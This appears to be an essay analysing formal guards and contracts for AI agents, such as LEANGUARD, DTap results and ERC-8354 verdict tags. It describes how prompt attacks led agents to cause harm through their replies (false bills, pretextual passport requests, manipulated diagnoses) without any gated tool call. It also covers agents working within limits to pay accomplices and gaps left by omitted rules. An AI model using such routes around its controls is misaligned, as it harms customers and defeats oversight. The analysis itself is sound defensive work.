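LEANGUARD's results show that a gate on tool calls can miss a lot of harm. In the DTap tests, 289 attacks succeeded despite the guard. The guard allowed no state-changing calls in any of these attacks, and no calls at all in 158 of them. The harm came from what the agent said, such as a false bill amount, a request for passport details under a pretext or a manipulated diagnosis. For customer-service and travel attacks that relied entirely on the text of the reply, the guard reduced the success rate only from 41.0% to 30.2%.

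The contract limits losses but doesn't certify good conduct. An agent could pay five accomplices $200 each without breaking a rule, but the daily limit would still block a sixth payment. The retailer can also treat messages as actions and put them through the gate, where a rule might require any amount in a message to match the payment request.

For clauses that need judgement, Ciliberto and colleagues let the parties appoint an "expert", such as a particular model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth. In their travel example, the agent asks for a second rating of the agency's favourite hotel and gets the same recorded score, 5 out of 10. Reusing the recorded rating stops the agent from asking until it gets the answer it wants, but the expert can still be wrong.

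That argument is convincing for refunds because the harm is financial and a limit on total refunds can cap it. It is much weaker for medical advice, where a single sentence telling a patient to ignore an allergy can do the harm and limits on tool calls don't reduce it. An operator in that field needs a well-tested guard model or a person to read the replies.

### Rules can omit what matters

Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcing an agreement can't repair one that says the wrong thing. The judge's remaining complaints about LEANGUARD include examples of this. The Lean rules didn't stop the agent from handing customers to human staff too early, and they didn't limit the total extra data it could add to a phone plan, although the written policy required both.

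Designers can limit the harm from some omissions by refusing whatever the rules don't mention. LEANGUARD refuses calls to tools without a permit and calls whose effects it can't work out. On DTap, it stopped 5,792 calls because it couldn't work out their effects, and nearly half of these were general shell commands. If designers forget to include a tool in the rules, the result is then lost work rather than an unexpected payment. But this doesn't help when they permit refunds and forget a condition, such as requiring the customer to return the goods first.

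Broader conditions help with some of those cases. A fraudster can get round a $200 limit on each refund by splitting a large claim into several small ones, but a limit on the total applies however the claim is split. Tegmark and Omohundro would have people write the specifications, with AI helping them find what they have left out.

A rule that nobody thought of is also missing from the prompt, so moving the other rules into a gate doesn't create the gap. The retailer is better off enforcing the rules it can write down, as long as it doesn't drop its fraud team and guard model because the agent now has proofs.

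### "Verified" can sound like more than it covers

This last risk is real because few people will read the table. In the discussion of ERC-8354, a contributor who publishes signed verdicts about agents warned that different guarantees easily merge into "one green checkmark". The draft now recommends a tag that records how each verdict was reached, so that other software can distinguish a zero-knowledge proof from an agent's report about itself. It also forbids implementers from treating a valid verdict as evidence that the policy is safe.

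A tag helps software, but customers see whatever sentence the retailer puts on the screen. "Verified AI agent" encourages them to believe the agent's answers. The proofs support a narrower claim, such as "Our payment system blocks refunds above $200", which doesn't cover the agent's answers. A claim can become much narrower when it is rewritten so that an auditor can check it. Zhao's checkable version of "a person approves every external email" covered only emails with attachments, in one month, and let a person approve several documents at once.

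Supporters can fairly reply that people already use certificates with a narrow scope. A lift inspection doesn't mislead tenants about the roof, because the certificate is clearly labelled as covering the lift. AI companies have a commercial reason to be vaguer about scope, so insurers and regulators would do well to approve the wording along with the proofs.

### Assumptions that nobody checks

The promise is only as reliable as its assumptions, and it is easy to write "the payment company accepts no other key" without ever trying another key. An untested assumption like this gives no more assurance than the retailer's word.

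Ciliberto and colleagues respond by assigning each assumption to a party responsible for it. None of the assumptions concerns the agent, so the parties can justify each one once and rely on it for every agent that runs on the system. For the refund contract, each row would need a responsible firm, a test and the date of the last test. The bypass test from *ZeroGate* suits the gate row. The insurer can test the rules by submitting a $201 refund, and can test the log by comparing it with the payment company's statement.

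Some assumptions have no good test. It would be expensive to confirm that the identity company examined every passport carefully, so the insurer has to rely on the remedy, which may not cover the loss. If 50 fraudsters hold verified accounts and each takes one $200 refund, the loss is $10,000. A guarantee capped at $5,000 would cover half of that, or nothing if the company that issued it had gone bankrupt.

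Labels also go out of date. A hardware report loses its value when researchers break that processor, and a bypass test is weak evidence about the gate after the retailer rebuilds its servers. The contract could give every label an expiry date and change the label to "asserted" when the test lapses. For the three rows that support the spending promise, the payment company could also stop paying refunds until somebody repeats the test.
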